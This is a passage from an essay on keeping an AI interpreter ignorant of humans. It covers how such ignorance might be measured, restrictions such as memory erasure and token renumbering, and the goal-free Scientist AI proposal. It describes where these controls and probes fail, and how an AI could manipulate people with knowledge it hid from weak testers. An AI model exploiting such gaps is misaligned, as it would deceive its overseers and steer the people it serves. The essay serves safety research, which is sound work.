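A sceptical commenter on Arbital finds it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could mostly control until it began thinking about people. The commenter thinks such a failure would suggest a deep problem that would probably cause trouble in another way.

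These objections are strongest when ignorance is the only safeguard. If there are others, ignorance can still help by making manipulation slower or less reliable, as it did for the adversary that had practised on Q-learning instead of human data. But developers would need to know how ignorant their AI was, or they might relax the other safeguards without good reason.

### Detecting knowledge of people without teaching it

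A reply under Christiano's post explains why this is difficult to measure. To keep a model from knowing something, developers usually train it against a second program that tries to extract the forbidden information from the model's internal states, and they continue until that program fails.

Garrabrant gave the example of a credit-scoring system that should not use race. Developers can train another network to guess each applicant's race from the system's last layer, then adjust the system so that the guesses fail. This works because applicants differ in race, so the second network can learn how the last layer relates to race from some applicants and then guess the race of others.

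General facts about human nature don't vary in this way, and developers can't repeat the training in a world where people are different. If they train the second program to answer questions about humans, it may learn the answers from that training, in which case its success wouldn't be evidence about the model. If they limit its training or computing power to prevent this, the model might contain a lot of information about people in a form that the weaker program can't read.

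A useful test would be to train two copies of the second program on the same questions about people, but give only one copy the interpreter's activations. If that copy scored 85% on new questions and the other scored 70%, the gap would be evidence that the activations contained useful information. If both scored 70%, the interpreter might still contain information that the program had failed to find.

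The experiment with an invented population of simple programs offers a cleaner measurement, because the experimenters can change the population. They could toss a coin to decide whether the programs grant any request that arrives twice, train a language model on their messages, and let an interpreter study it. They would then remove the language model and have a tester guess the result of the coin toss from the interpreter's activations. If the tester is right with probability *q* over many repetitions, the activations hold at least

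1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits about the habit. For *q* = 0.9, this is about 0.53 bits. A tester who did no better than chance would not have shown that the interpreter was ignorant, only that this tester had found nothing.

An interpreter can also learn about humans from the test questions. Asking it how often players refuse two coins out of ten reveals that they sometimes refuse free money, even if experimenters withhold the right answer. Experimenters could avoid this by testing a copy of the interpreter and deleting the copy afterwards.

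Garrabrant thought a satisfactory measure of whether a system was modelling humans would need a concept nobody had invented yet. He called it "logical mutual information" and said he didn't know exactly what it meant. Developers who restricted an interpreter would therefore struggle to confirm that the restrictions had worked.

### Restricting the interpreter

Developers could still limit what an interpreter sees, keeps or reports. Support for these restrictions varies, and no one has tested any of them on a human-ignorant interpreter.

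| Restriction | What it would block | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study only small or non-language models | Most knowledge of people, if the training data contains little | Findings may not apply to large language models | Related experiments |
| Replace tokens with arbitrary numbers | Recognition of familiar words and symbols | People must translate the findings back | Related experiments, with mixed results |
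| Show one component at a time | Running or copying the whole model | The interpreter cannot trace a mechanism through the network | Argument alone |
| Keep no memory between tasks | Use of the knowledge in later jobs | The interpreter must start afresh each time | Related experiments |
| Leave labels to people | Learning from labels what features refer to | A great deal of human work | Related experiments, with mixed results |

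Whether a network is safe to study depends more on its training data than on its size. Dezfouli and colleagues considered networks with only 3 to 10 cells to imitate human choices, and these were still enough to train adversaries that steered people. Nanda and colleagues' networks for modular addition could have taught an interpreter almost nothing about people, and a chess network that learned by playing itself would also be fairly safe. But methods developed on simple networks have often failed on real language models, so the interpreter might become skilled at studying simple networks without being able to study language models.

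Replacing tokens with arbitrary numbers resembles a substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another. The English alphabet can be rearranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, yet people solve these ciphers in newspaper puzzles because they know which patterns to expect. An interpreter that knew no human language would have nothing to match the patterns against, but token numbers would already be arbitrary to it. Replacing the tokens would help mainly by hiding numerals and mathematical symbols that the interpreter might recognise. It would not stop the interpreter from running or copying the model, because renumbering the tokens doesn't change the computation.

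An interpreter shown one component at a time couldn't run the model unless it could save the components and assemble them later. But even a single component can be informative, as Liu and Deng's analysis of individual features showed. Under this restriction, someone else would also have to explain how the components work together, which may be what developers most want help with.

Erasing the interpreter's memory between jobs would protect later jobs but not the current one, as the biology experiments suggest. It would also make hints from many jobs harder for the interpreter to combine. Operators would have to restore the interpreter's weights, erase its notes, and avoid giving it old reports that contained the same information.

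Having people label the features would keep the word "flattery" out of the interpreter's notes and let people judge which mechanisms were deceptive. But at five minutes per feature, labelling a million features would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. The interpreter could also still use unlabelled features, since the features that predicted clicks on headlines worked without names. The operators' follow-up questions could themselves act as labels. If the operators picked one feature out of a million for closer study, their choice would give the interpreter up to 20 bits of information about their interests.

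Another restriction would let the interpreter receive knowledge of people but prevent that knowledge from affecting its actions. *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, linked in the discussion under Christiano's post, roughly outlines an idea along these lines, supported only by argument. It treats an AI's policy as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each possible world, and has the developers select the best policy from an allowed set. They might allow only policies under which the interpreter acts the same way whatever people are like. But a language model depends partly on what people are like, so an accurate report on it does too, and this rule would prevent the interpreter from doing its job.

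Combining several restrictions is more promising than relying on one. An interpreter could study a language model's structure and function, predict the results of switching parts off, and leave the labelling to people. Its operators could then remove the model, erase the notes and restore the interpreter's earlier weights. These steps would make it harder for the interpreter to use what it had learned against anyone later. They would not stop it from learning about humans during the job, and it would still need to run the model to test its predictions.

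### A scientific AI that may know about people

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of scientific AI, whose safety depends on its having no goals. This Scientist AI would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions with estimated probabilities, without trying to change the world or please anyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model agents such as humans without being one. They want the Scientist AI to explain human behaviour so that it can judge whether another AI's proposed action might cause harm. Learning about people from a language model would therefore be part of its work. The danger is that goals could emerge unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues plan to reduce this risk with several measures, including a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real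 world. If those measures failed, the resulting agent would already have the human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to withhold.
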